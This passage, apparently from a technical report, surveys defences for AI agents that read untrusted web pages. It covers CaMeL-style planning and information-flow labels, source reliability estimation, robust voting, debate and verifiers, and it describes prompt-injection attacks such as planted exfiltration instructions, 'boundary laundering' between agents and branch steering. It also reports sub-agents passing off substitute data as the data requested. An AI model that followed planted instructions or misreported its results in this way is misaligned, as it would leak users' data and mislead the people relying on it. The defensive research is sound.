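The third option is a value of a fixed type, such as a date, a yes or no, or one item from a list. FIDES can enforce the type by constrained decoding, in which the software lets the model produce only output that fits the type. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A date from the past ten years carries fewer than 12 bits, while free text has no such limit. None of these answers has room for an instruction to e-mail the company's files to a stranger. A policy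 can therefore let the planner act on a yes or no from an untrusted page but not on a sentence from the same page.

The answers an oracle is allowed to give affect accuracy as well as security. If it can answer only yes or no, it has to report an unreachable register as "no". Allowing "recalled", "not recalled", "no entry" and "page did not open" separates these cases and still takes only two bits.

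When the oracle has several pages to read, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each page its own reader, which can return only a restricted answer. A malicious page can then falsify only the answer about itself, whereas with a single reader for all the pages it could also change the answers about the others.

### Messages between agents

CaMeL was originally designed for one agent, and protecting each agent in a group separately does not protect the group. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with a system made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside address.

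The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's plan was to paste the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as its user's, so its planner read the planted text as a trusted instruction and added a step to e-mail the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to another. The battery system would have the same weakness if the orchestrator pasted the oracle's summary into its instructions to the writer.

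The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every message to a sub-agent into an instruction and a set of variables. The sub-agent's planner can read the instruction but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Variables keep their tags when they are passed to the sub-agent. The orchestrator could tell the writer to draft a notice from the attached finding, but the finding would have to go in a variable.

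### How much protection, at what cost

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, which contains 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, along with attacks planted in the data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made the attacks harder in *AutoDojo* by using software to revise them based on which ones worked. Of the ten defences they tried, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion more than any other defence.

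Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tasks among an orchestrator and several sub-agents, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents succeeded because of boundary laundering.

The averages combine very different results from different models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. These attacks were fixed in advance, so the low rates for newer models may not hold against attacks that adapt. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks that Ma and colleagues tried, but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. GPT-5.5's result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is safe without CaMeL.

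Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in performance on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. These systems had no security policies, so the losses came from planning in advance. Adding policies can reduce completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

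Costa and colleagues' results for FIDES, with the older model GPT-4o, show how much the cost depends on the work:

| Tasks completed without attacks (%) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Share of tasks whose next step depends on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

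Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks, none succeeded against either system by the researchers' own count. That count excluded attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions, although altered text is exactly the risk when an orchestrator relies on an oracle. OpenAI's o1, a stronger planner, reduced the performance lost to the checks, raising FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

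Some newer defences reduce task completion less. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent and ROPE, two systems that restrict an agent's actions, lowered it by at most 7 points. They did not stop every attack, however, and some of the researchers who ran the tests also designed ROPE.

### When the next step depends on what the oracle reads

Research rarely goes entirely to plan. A recall notice may refer to another notice, or the oracle may find that the supplier also sold the battery under a different name. An ordinary research agent would search again, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths its planner laid out in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this limitation caused most of the task failures under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL.

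They also saw sub-agents return data for a similar machine or period when they could not find the data requested. The orchestrator's program had already been written, and it sometimes treated the substitute as the data it had asked for. In the battery case, the oracle could fail to find revision B and answer for revision A instead, which would trigger the wrong branch.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly accept the objection. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they consider the security worth this limitation. Many jobs don't require an agent that can do anything. An assistant that tells colleagues about the user's holiday has to look up their names, but the names don't change what it does next.

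A more ambitious reply is to plan for possible surprises in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost every step depends on what appears. The planner writes a program with branches for situations that might arise. As the program runs, a quarantined model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and its answers determine which branches run. These plans had 39.7 branches on average, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran. CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo had an average of 3.7 branches.

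The method works, but the agent completes far fewer tasks. Without the restriction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically graded tasks. With it, the agent completed 57% of those tasks in at least one of five attempts, and 28% on the first attempt. Foerster and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as models get better at planning, since success depended mostly on the planner. FIDES is more flexible because its planner can look at a restricted answer before choosing the next action. But in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a FIDES version of the agent used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many.

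A simpler compromise is possible for an oracle, because the principle forbids consequential actions and a search of the public web usually isn't one. The manufacturer could let the oracle follow links and revise its searches freely, as long as it had no other tools or access to company files and the other agents treated its whole report as untrusted. An attacker who took over this oracle could waste its searches or make it return a false answer. The attacker could also learn whatever the orchestrator had told the oracle, because websites can record the addresses it requests. The orchestrator should therefore leave secrets out of its question.

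### What the guarantee covers

If the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right, CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a tool call to the plan and that no call that breaks a policy will run. It does not guarantee that the plan is good, or protect against malicious text that the user pastes into the request.

The software can also contain gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter labels a changed variable as secret only if the program actually makes the change. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when an account balance is low. Anyone who sees that the variable is unchanged can infer that the balance is not low, but the variable is still labelled public. They also found that CaMeL could leak one bit each time it retried a blocked plan. Multi-CaMeL does not retry, but it inherits the labelling gap, which could in principle let untrusted data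 into an instruction.

Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and a computer-checked proof of a stronger property called noninterference. This means, roughly, that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of any result labelled as trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A designer can make exceptions, but each one needs an explicit command that a reviewer can find. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

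None of these guarantees makes the oracle's answer true. Suppose the supplier has recalled revision B, but the plan fetches a forged register entry and the reader answers "no". The answer has the right type, the plan has a branch for it and the dealers' addresses come from the company's own list. Every check passes, and the system tells the dealers that a dangerous battery is safe. The one-bit limit restricts how much an attacker can communicate to the planner, but one bit is enough to choose the most harmful branch. The same thing would happen if the reader misread a genuine entry.

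Foerster and colleagues call the deliberate version "branch steering". In their tests, a fake cookie banner led the agent to a website of the attacker's choice, even though the agent kept to its plan. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but each defence failed against some attacks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise finds that trusted planning alone does not stop untrusted values from influencing which permitted branch a program takes.

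A designer can limit the damage by changing what each answer triggers. A "yes" might pause sales automatically, since a false alarm is easy to reverse, while a "no" might go to a safety engineer for review before anyone writes to the dealers. This works best if requests for review are rare. Willison warns that people who have to approve every action soon learn to click "OK" without looking.

A stricter policy could require the answer itself to come from a trusted source. The system would then ignore the forum post and the imitation register, but someone would first have to decide which sources to label as trusted. In FIDES, that label depends on where the data came from and who could have altered it. A genuine register entry would get the label even if a clerk had typed the wrong revision letter.

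## The view that sources should be weighed by their record

FIDES labels every piece of data as either trusted or untrusted. A trade magazine with thirty years of accurate reporting would probably get the same "untrusted" label as an anonymous forum post, since both come from the open web. People who favour weighing sources by their record want the system to estimate how often each source is right and use that estimate to decide how much a report should change its conclusions. It would also give two pages that repeat the same press release about as much weight as one.

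The approach treats everything the oracle retrieves as testimony. When the oracle reads on a page that the supplier recalled revision B, it has observed only the page. A real recall would explain the page, but so would an author who misread a notice about revision A, or a competitor who planted the page to hurt sales. The system has to estimate how probable each explanation is.

### Separating facts from claims

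Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has based a proposal for a new kind of AI on this distinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own and would only estimate the probability that statements about the world are true. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, is developing it.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe software that would first convert each item of the system's training text into one of two forms. It would record direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and almost everything else as a "communication act", meaning that a named source made a certain claim in a certain place on a certain date. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, puts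 claims in scientific papers in this group along with tweets. Such a record can be true even if the claim is false. For example, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that the Flat Earth Society did publish a statement in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.

During training, the system would have to explain why each source made its claim. It must always consider the possibility that the claim is true, and it can add other explanations, such as the author's motives. 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on such topics, describes the aim as finding the combination of underlying facts that best explains everything in the data. If a regulator, a supplier and several owners all mention a recall, a single real recall explains all their statements. A user could then ask the trained system whether the recall happened, rather than what people tend to write about it.

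When several explanations fit the data, the system would average over them instead of choosing one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents this as protection against overconfidence. If a real recall and a planted page explained the search results equally well, the system should give the recall an intermediate probability, which a cautious agent could act on.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, imagine that someone floods the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, while Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who publish such sentences. But Scientist AI would have to recognise that the sentences have a common origin, and it could mistake a thousand websites with different names and writing styles for a thousand independent sources.

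An audience member at Bengio's talk raised a related worry, that an attacker who knew about the method could poison the data. Bengio replied that the software would use the factual form only for well-established material and attach a website and date to the rest. That would keep a planted claim from entering the data as a fact, but the system would still have to decide how much weight to give it. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarially chosen data and prompt injection from their guarantees. They also describe what the conversion software must achieve but don't give a finished method for doing it.

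So far Scientist AI is mostly a design. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale system would cost billions. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, or arrive in time to matter. But an oracle can adopt the basic distinction between a source's claim and a fact without any new training. It can return "the regulator's register lists a recall of revision B, entry dated 3 March" instead of "revision B was recalled", so that the orchestrator can decide how much to trust the register.

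### How much one report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to calculate this. Let *H* be the claim that the supplier recalled revision B, and *E* the event that a source reports it. The rule states that

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*),

where P(*H* | *E*) means the probability of *H* given *E*. The same formula holds for "not *H*". Dividing one by the other removes P(*E*) and leaves

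P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)].

After a report, the odds that the claim is true equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the manufacturer starts with a 10% probability that the supplier has recalled revision B, perhaps because about one battery model in ten has had a recall. The prior odds are 1 to 9. A trade website reports a recall in 80% of cases where one has happened and in 5% of cases where none has. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so a report of a recall raises the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. The probability isn't higher, even though the website rarely raises false alarms, because recalls are uncommon.

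Reducing false reports helps more than catching every recall. If the website reported all real recalls instead of 80%, the ratio would rise only from 16 to 20. If it cut its false reports from 5% to 1%, the ratio would rise to 80.

The absence of a report is also evidence. If the oracle searches the website and finds no report, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability of a recall falls from 10% to about 2%. If the website refused the connection, and would have done so whether or not there was a recall, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

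Suppose a second website with the same record also reports the recall. If its errors are independent of the first website's, the ratios multiply to 16 × 16 = 256 and the probability rises to about 97%. If the second website copied the first, it would have carried the same report whether or not the recall was real. Its report therefore has a ratio of 1, and the probability remains 64%. The manufacturer would be far too confident if it counted the copy as independent evidence.

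A record compiled from honest mistakes can also mislead if someone may have tampered with the page. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker planted the page to report a recall regardless of the facts, and otherwise the usual error rates apply. The probability of seeing the report is then

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.84 if the recall is real, and
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 if it is not.

The ratio falls from 16 to 3.5, and the probability of a recall from 64% to 28%.

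These inputs are rough guesses, and someone with a different prior will get a different answer. But in this calculation, the chance of planting affects the answer much more than any plausible change in the website's ordinary accuracy would.

### When one party may control every page

Checking a doubtful page against other pages works if an attacker would have to plant each one separately, but one party may be behind all of them.

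Let *q* be the probability that, if there has been no recall, a single party controls every page the oracle finds and makes them all report one. Let *E* be the event that all the pages report a recall. If there has been no recall, *E* happens at least whenever that party is in control, so P(*E* | not *H*) ≥ *q*. No probability can exceed 1, so P(*E* | *H*) ≤ 1. Therefore

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*) ≤ 1 / *q*.

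The result does not depend on how many pages the oracle finds. With *q* = 20%, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5, so the probability of a recall can rise from 10% to at most 36%.

Extra agreement can even lower the estimate. If the websites are independent when nobody controls them, with the same 80% and 5% rates as before, the ratio is about 3.5 for one or two pages that report a recall but drops to 1.4 for ten. Ten honest websites that each miss one recall in five would all report a real one only 11% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests that a single author may be behind them. In practice, news of a serious recall spreads widely and honest pages agree more often than this, which brings the ratio closer to 5 but cannot push it higher. A few dissenting pages would not prove that the rest are honest, since an attacker who understood the argument could plant those as well.

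To reach 95% from a prior of 10%, the manufacturer would need a ratio of 171, which is possible only if *q* is below about 0.6%. Another page of search results lowers *q* only a little, but an entry in a register that the suspected party cannot alter lowers it much more, because the register's owner would also have to be corrupt or mistaken for all the reports to be false.

The same argument applies to an oracle, because everything the orchestrator learns about the recall comes through that one agent, just as if one party controlled all the pages. If there is a 5% chance that the oracle would report a nonexistent recall, because of a hidden instruction or a simple misreading, its report has a ratio of at most 20. The probability that the recall exists is then at most 69%, even if the report cites a dozen independent registers.

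Ordinary errors in relaying a message impose a similar limit. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model must estimate which of two urns a coloured chip came from, based on a reporter's statement of its colour. If the reporter tells the truth with probability *r*, the report's likelihood ratio is at most *r* / (1 − *r*), even when knowing the colour would settle the question.

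In the battery case, suppose the oracle relays the trade website's position correctly 95% of the time and reverses it otherwise. If the recall is real, the oracle will report it with probability 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. If there is no recall, the oracle will still report one with probability 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which nearly doubles the website's false alarm rate of 0.05. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 8, half the website's own ratio, so the probability of a recall after the oracle reports one is 47% instead of 64%.

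This is another reason to pass on original passages, as Hirsch and colleagues tried with AI-Q, preferably by having the harness attach a copy. The oracle could still leave out contrary evidence through its choice of pages, but it could no longer change "revision A" to "revision B".

### Working out which sources are reliable

The calculation needs error rates, and few websites publish theirs. If the system already had the right answers, it could check each source's past statements against them. Usually it has to estimate the answers and the sources' reliability together, using methods called truth discovery.

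Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the usual procedure. The software starts by giving every source the same weight. For each question, it chooses the answer with the most weight behind it. It then raises the weight of sources that often gave the chosen answers, lowers the weight of the others, and chooses again, repeating these steps until the results settle. The procedure is circular because it uses the sources' weights to choose answers and the chosen answers to set the weights, but with enough overlapping statements it can converge on something useful.

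The survey illustrates this with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | (tie) |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya |
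| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right every time. A method that gave it enough weight would break the tie over Gandhi correctly and choose Hawaii over the majority's answer, Kenya. Li and colleagues present this as the advantage of truth discovery over voting. But a method could not reach that result from the table alone. Sources 2 and 3 each agree with another source on four politicians, in matching patterns, so nothing in the eighteen entries favours one over the other. The method would need a longer record or some known answers. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers improves results, and warn that starting with equal weights works badly when most sources are wrong.

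For yes-or-no questions, some methods estimate how often each source reports something that happened and how often it reports something that did not (80% and 5% in the battery example). Sources that have made only one or two statements are harder to rate, so one method gives a range for their reliability instead of a single figure.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied truth discovery to much of the web. At Google, 16 programs had extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from web pages. The researchers assumed that a source with accuracy *A* gives the true value with probability *A* and spreads its errors evenly over *n* false values. With *A* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, a source gives any particular false value only 2% of the time, so the likelihood ratio favouring the value it states over any one rival is 0.8 / 0.02 =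 40. Once the software has estimated how probable each fact is, it resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts on that source's pages.

The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did, so the researchers estimated the two kinds of error separately. In their example, five programs read eight pages about Obama's nationality. Four of the pages give the USA and only two give Kenya, but the programs return "USA" and "Kenya" twelve times each. The programs that agree with each other are probably reading correctly, so the model attributes most of the extra "Kenya" results to the others. An agent system needs the same separation, so that if the oracle misreads a notice about revision A, the error goes on the oracle's record and not the regulator's.

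The researchers obtained scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. When they checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand, 85 met all their standards for trustworthiness. Popularity was evidently a poor substitute for a record of accuracy. Only 20 of those 85 websites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a page. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% on PageRank, but all 15 were in the lower half for accuracy.

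Known answers helped here too. Starting with accuracy estimates based on Freebase, an existing database of facts, cut the software's average squared error in judging facts from 0.105 to 0.054. Thin records were a bigger obstacle, since three-quarters of the pages yielded fewer than five facts each. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by combining small pages from the same website, which is reasonable for a register but less so for a forum where anyone can post.

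An oracle can have a record too, and a single overall score may hide large differences between subjects. In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) tested an oracle built on GPT-4o for Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains. They asked it to settle 1,660 bets on real events from the website Polymarket. It was right 89.3% of the time overall, but 99.7% on sport and 84.3% on politics. If its error rate were the same whether the true answer was yes or no, its answer would have a likelihood ratio of over 300 on a sports question and only about 5 on a political one.

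### Detecting copies

A copied report adds no new evidence, so the system also needs to identify which sources are independent. Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying because accurate sources agree anyway. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues give this as the main principle behind copy detection, and Dong and colleagues show why it works with their model of errors.

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources work independently, they both give the right answer 64% of the time. If one copies the other, they do so 80% of the time. Agreement on a right answer therefore favours copying by a ratio of only 0.80 / 0.64 = 1.25. Independent sources give the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time, while a source and its copy do so 20% of the time, so one shared mistake favours copying by a ratio of 50.

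The method fails to detect copying when the copied source is accurate, because there are few mistakes to share. In the recall question, twenty websites may repeat the regulator's notice accurately for years, and the system cannot tell from their answers alone that they all depend on it. If a clerk then types the wrong revision letter, all twenty will repeat the error, and the system may take them for twenty independent confirmations.

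Some methods also look for copying by comparing when sources change their answers, since a copy tends to follow the original. Others use known connections, such as who follows and reposts whom on Twitter, or group related sources and count each group as one source. An oracle that reads the full text could also spot identical phrases or a link to the same notice. But Dong and colleagues left copying across the web as a whole as an unsolved problem, so their system could count a false statement many times if enough websites had copied it from one another.

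### Combining answers so that a few pages cannot decide

Even weighing sources well may not protect a model that reads all its pages together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each page its own reader, which is safer, but the system then needs a rule for combining the readers' answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues provided one with their RobustRAG method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024).

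RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each page separately. If the answer is one of a few options, software counts the votes. If it is free text, the software extracts keywords from the answers, drops those that appear in too few answers, and gives the rest to the model to write a final answer.

In the voting version, replacing one honest page with a planted one can take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the lead is more than 2*k* votes, then no *k* planted pages can change the result. Suppose eight of ten readers find that the supplier recalled revision B and two find that it did not. Replacing two pages leaves "recalled" ahead by at least six votes to four, while replacing three could produce a tie. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whatever the attacker writes, including hidden instructions, because each page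 can affect only its own reader's vote. For free text, the software has to consider every set of keywords that the planted pages could produce and check that the final answer would be correct in each case.

The certificate depends on *k*, which the designer has to assume. If an attacker can plant one page among the search results, planting six may be only slightly harder, and then the vote protects the attacker's answer. The 1/*q* bound describes the same weakness. Reading each page separately also misses any answer that depends on combining two pages. If the recall notice lists only serial numbers and a different page shows that those numbers belong to revision B, no single reader can connect them.

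RobustRAG gives every page one vote regardless of its record. Shen, Imana and colleagues changed this in *ReliabilityRAG* (2025). Their software finds the largest group of pages whose answers do not contradict each other. If there is more than one such group, it picks the one whose pages have stronger signs of reliability, such as a high position in the search results. An attacker would then have to place several consistent pages near the top of the results, which is harder than getting them onto the list. However, position is only a rough stand-in for accuracy, since PageRank was only weakly related to accuracy in Dong and colleagues' data.

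### What blockchains do

Developers of blockchain oracles have faced these problems for years with money at risk. A lending program on a blockchain might automatically sell a borrower's assets if an oracle reports that their price has fallen. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, cites losses of over $400 million in 41 attacks on such oracles in 2022.

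Chainlink collects answers from many independently run computers and combines them. For prices, it usually takes the median, the middle value when the answers are sorted. If five computers report 100, 101, 101, 102 and 5,000, the average is about 1,081 but the median is 101. An attacker would have to control at least three of the five computers to push the median outside the range of the honest answers.

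Taking the median of the computers' reports gives no protection if they all read the same distorted price. An attacker can trade heavily on a small exchange for a few minutes, and every computer that watches that exchange will then accurately report an artificial price. An oracle that consults five websites has the same problem if all five took their story from one false press release.

A median is also meaningless for a question such as whether a recall has taken place. UMA, another blockchain oracle, handles such questions by letting anyone who puts down a deposit propose an answer. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the system accepts the answer. If someone objects, holders of UMA's token vote, which takes another 48 to 96 hours. Those who vote for the losing answer lose some of their tokens. Only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, so most answers are quick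 and cheap.

The arrangement works only if someone would notice a false answer and gain from challenging it. Bettors with money on the outcome have that motive. In the battery manufacturer's system, nobody would lose a deposit over a wrong report, but the company could copy the delay. It could send the oracle's finding to its safety engineers and the supplier, wait a day, and write to the dealers only if no one objected. Kota also tested groups of language models as a cheaper way to settle bets, and recommends sending questions to people when the models disagree.

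### Approved lists and signed data

The strictest form of this view gives full weight to sources on an approved list and none to the rest, so a designer can avoid estimating reliability. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events, works roughly this way. It names an authoritative source for each bet in advance, such as official statistics or a league's results, and its staff settle the bet using that source. A committee handles unclear cases. This is fast and makes one company clearly responsible, but people must choose the sources for every question.

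A list of approved sites keeps out forged pages, but it also keeps out accurate early reports in the trade press and perhaps a foreign regulator that nobody thought to include. If the oracle searches only the approved sites and reports "no recall found", the reason may be that the list is too short. Vass and colleagues expect fixed lists to become outdated and would prefer credibility scores that change over time. Such scores respond to new evidence, but they are easier to manipulate, because an attacker can earn a good score more easily than a place on a list that people maintain.

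A list of approved sources needs a way to confirm that a page really comes from one of them. Digital signatures can do this. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the data, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes even one letter of the data, the check fails.

Kamu's *Oracle-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies this to AI agents. The company sells software for querying data sets, and in its design the model gets answers from these data sets, never from web pages. The model receives descriptions of relevant data sets and writes a database query, which a separate computer runs. In one example, a user asks for the total trading volume of a digital currency over ten days. The computer returns about $4.04 billion, with a signed record of the query, the data set and its exact version. Anyone can later rerun the query on the same version and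 compare the results. If the figure is false, the signature identifies who supplied it.

To check for a recall, a signed copy of the regulator's whole register would be more useful than signed individual entries. An entry can prove that the regulator recorded a recall, but showing that it had recorded none by a given date requires the complete register for that date.

A signature establishes where the data came from but not whether it is true, so the regulator would sign a clerk's mistake too. It also can't show that the agent asked the right question. At launch, Kamu could not yet prove that its search had returned all the most relevant data sets, so an agent could run a correct query on last year's register and return a wrong answer with a valid signature.

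### Records that someone builds in order to exploit

A good record makes a source worth corrupting. An attacker can run an accurate website for years, then publish a false report when it would be profitable. Buying a respected website or breaking into one is quicker.

Most truth-discovery methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything, so a source can build a false reputation on easy facts. A thousand correct statements about battery sizes and voltages, which can take very little effort to produce, would count in favour of its statement about a recall. Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 high-scoring websites and failed 12 because too many of their facts were trivial, like a site about Hindi films that lists the language of each film as Hindi. They suggested giving less weight to facts that carry little information, which would make a false reputation harder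 to build.

A longer record does not solve the problem. Suppose that one in a hundred websites with excellent records belongs to someone who would report a false recall if it paid to do so. That person's website and an honest one would both have published a thousand correct facts, so their records would not distinguish them. For a report of a recall, *q* is still 1%, the likelihood ratio is at most 100 and the probability of a recall is at most 92%. Simply extrapolating from a thousand correct answers would give a ratio of around 1,000 and a probability of 99%.

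Defenders of the view can answer that records still make deception costly. Let *G* be what the attacker gains from a false report, *R* the future value of the good record, *D* any deposit and *p* the chance that someone exposes the lie. Lying pays only if

*G* > *p* × (*R* + *D*).

For routine questions, *G* is small, so a valuable record is good security. UMA's designers use the same reasoning when they aim to make controlling the vote cost more than any possible profit from it. The protection weakens as the stakes rise, and Polymarket, which uses UMA to settle bets, handled over $33 billion in trades in 2025. Ordinary websites put down no deposit.

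A system can also rate a source separately by subject, as some truth-discovery methods do, so that accuracy about voltages does not earn it trust about recalls. But high-stakes questions are rare, so few sources will have much of a record on them. For a decision as costly as stopping sales, the manufacturer may do better to look for evidence outside the website owner's control. For example, someone could phone the supplier on the number from an old invoice rather than the one on the page.

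## The view that other agents should question the oracle

On the fourth view, other agents should test the oracle's report before anyone acts on it, much as lawyers cross-examine a witness. The manufacturer has to decide whether to believe this particular report, and a website's record covers only its past ones.

The argument for this view is that questioning can expose a false report, while a true one should pass every test. One authentic document can be enough to disprove a false report. If the supplier has recalled revision B and the oracle reports that it has not, a notice, register entry or news story probably contradicts the report, and a second search may find it. If the oracle misread a notice, asking for the exact words should expose the mistake. If it left out awkward evidence, an opponent who gains by proving it wrong has a reason to bring that evidence up.

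Cross-examination also works on sources with no track record. An agent can't judge a website that appeared yesterday by its history, but it can still ask what the site's claim is based on. UMA relies on the same idea in letting anyone challenge a proposed answer.

### Debate before a judge

Suppose the oracle has wrongly reported that the supplier has not recalled revision B. In a debate, the orchestrator assigns one agent to argue that there is a recall and another to argue that there is not. Each opens with its best evidence and then replies to the other. A judge, which may be the orchestrator, reads the exchange and decides.

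The agent arguing against a recall might open with the notice the oracle found, which names only revision A. Its opponent could reply that the notice dates from before revision B went on sale, so it cannot show that revision B is safe. The first agent would then have to find better evidence or lose the point. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), software first selects supporting articles for one side and refuting articles for the other, and the judge can order another round if neither argument convinces it.

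The debaters in that exchange had only the pages they started with. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), each debater searches again in every round and revises its query in response to its opponent's last answer. In the battery case, if one debater mentioned that the old notice had a reference number, the other could search for later notices in the same series.

### A verifier that demands quotations

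A verifier splits the oracle's report into claims and requires a source passage for each one. A program checks that the passage appears word for word in the harness's copy of the page, and a model then judges whether the passage supports the claim. If the oracle reports that "the supplier recalled the battery" and the passage covers only a recall of revision A in Canada, the verifier sends the claim back.

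Jeong and colleagues use a related check, though without requiring exact quotations. They calculate a faithfulness score,

*F* = (statements that the retrieved text supports) / (all statements in the answer),

and let the debate end early only if both agents agree, both have *F* above 0.7 and both answers address the question. An average like this can hide the one error that matters. If four statements about the battery's voltage and size are supported and the fifth, about the recall, is not, *F* is 0.8 and the answer passes. A verifier for the manufacturer should therefore require support for the recall claim in particular.

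Microsoft sells a version of this check in Researcher, its research agent for office work. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes a feature called Critique, in which a second model reviews the first one's draft and requires a precise citation for every key claim. On a test of 100 research tasks, Critique raised the factual accuracy score by 2.58 points over the single-model version. Citations improved mainly because the system made better use of sources it already had.

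### A second oracle that searches separately

The orchestrator can also send the original question to another oracle without showing it the first report, because an oracle that has read "no recall found" may search for confirmation or stop early. A judge then compares the two answers. If they differ, the judge can read both search histories or order another search on the point of disagreement.

The experimental Council feature in Microsoft's Researcher works roughly this way. A model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where the reports agree and differ. Both full reports remain available, so a reader can check the summary against them.

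### Which methods bring in new evidence

A second oracle can bring in new evidence, unless it opens the same pages as the first. A debate can too, if the debaters can search. The quotation check, and any debate confined to the oracle's report, use only what the oracle has already found. These methods are often enough to catch a misreading, but not to detect that a page was forged.

There is a mathematical reason not to expect much from discussion alone. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that revise their beliefs after seeing one another's answers. If *p*ₜ is the probability that an agent gives to the right answer after round *t*, then in this model

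E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ.

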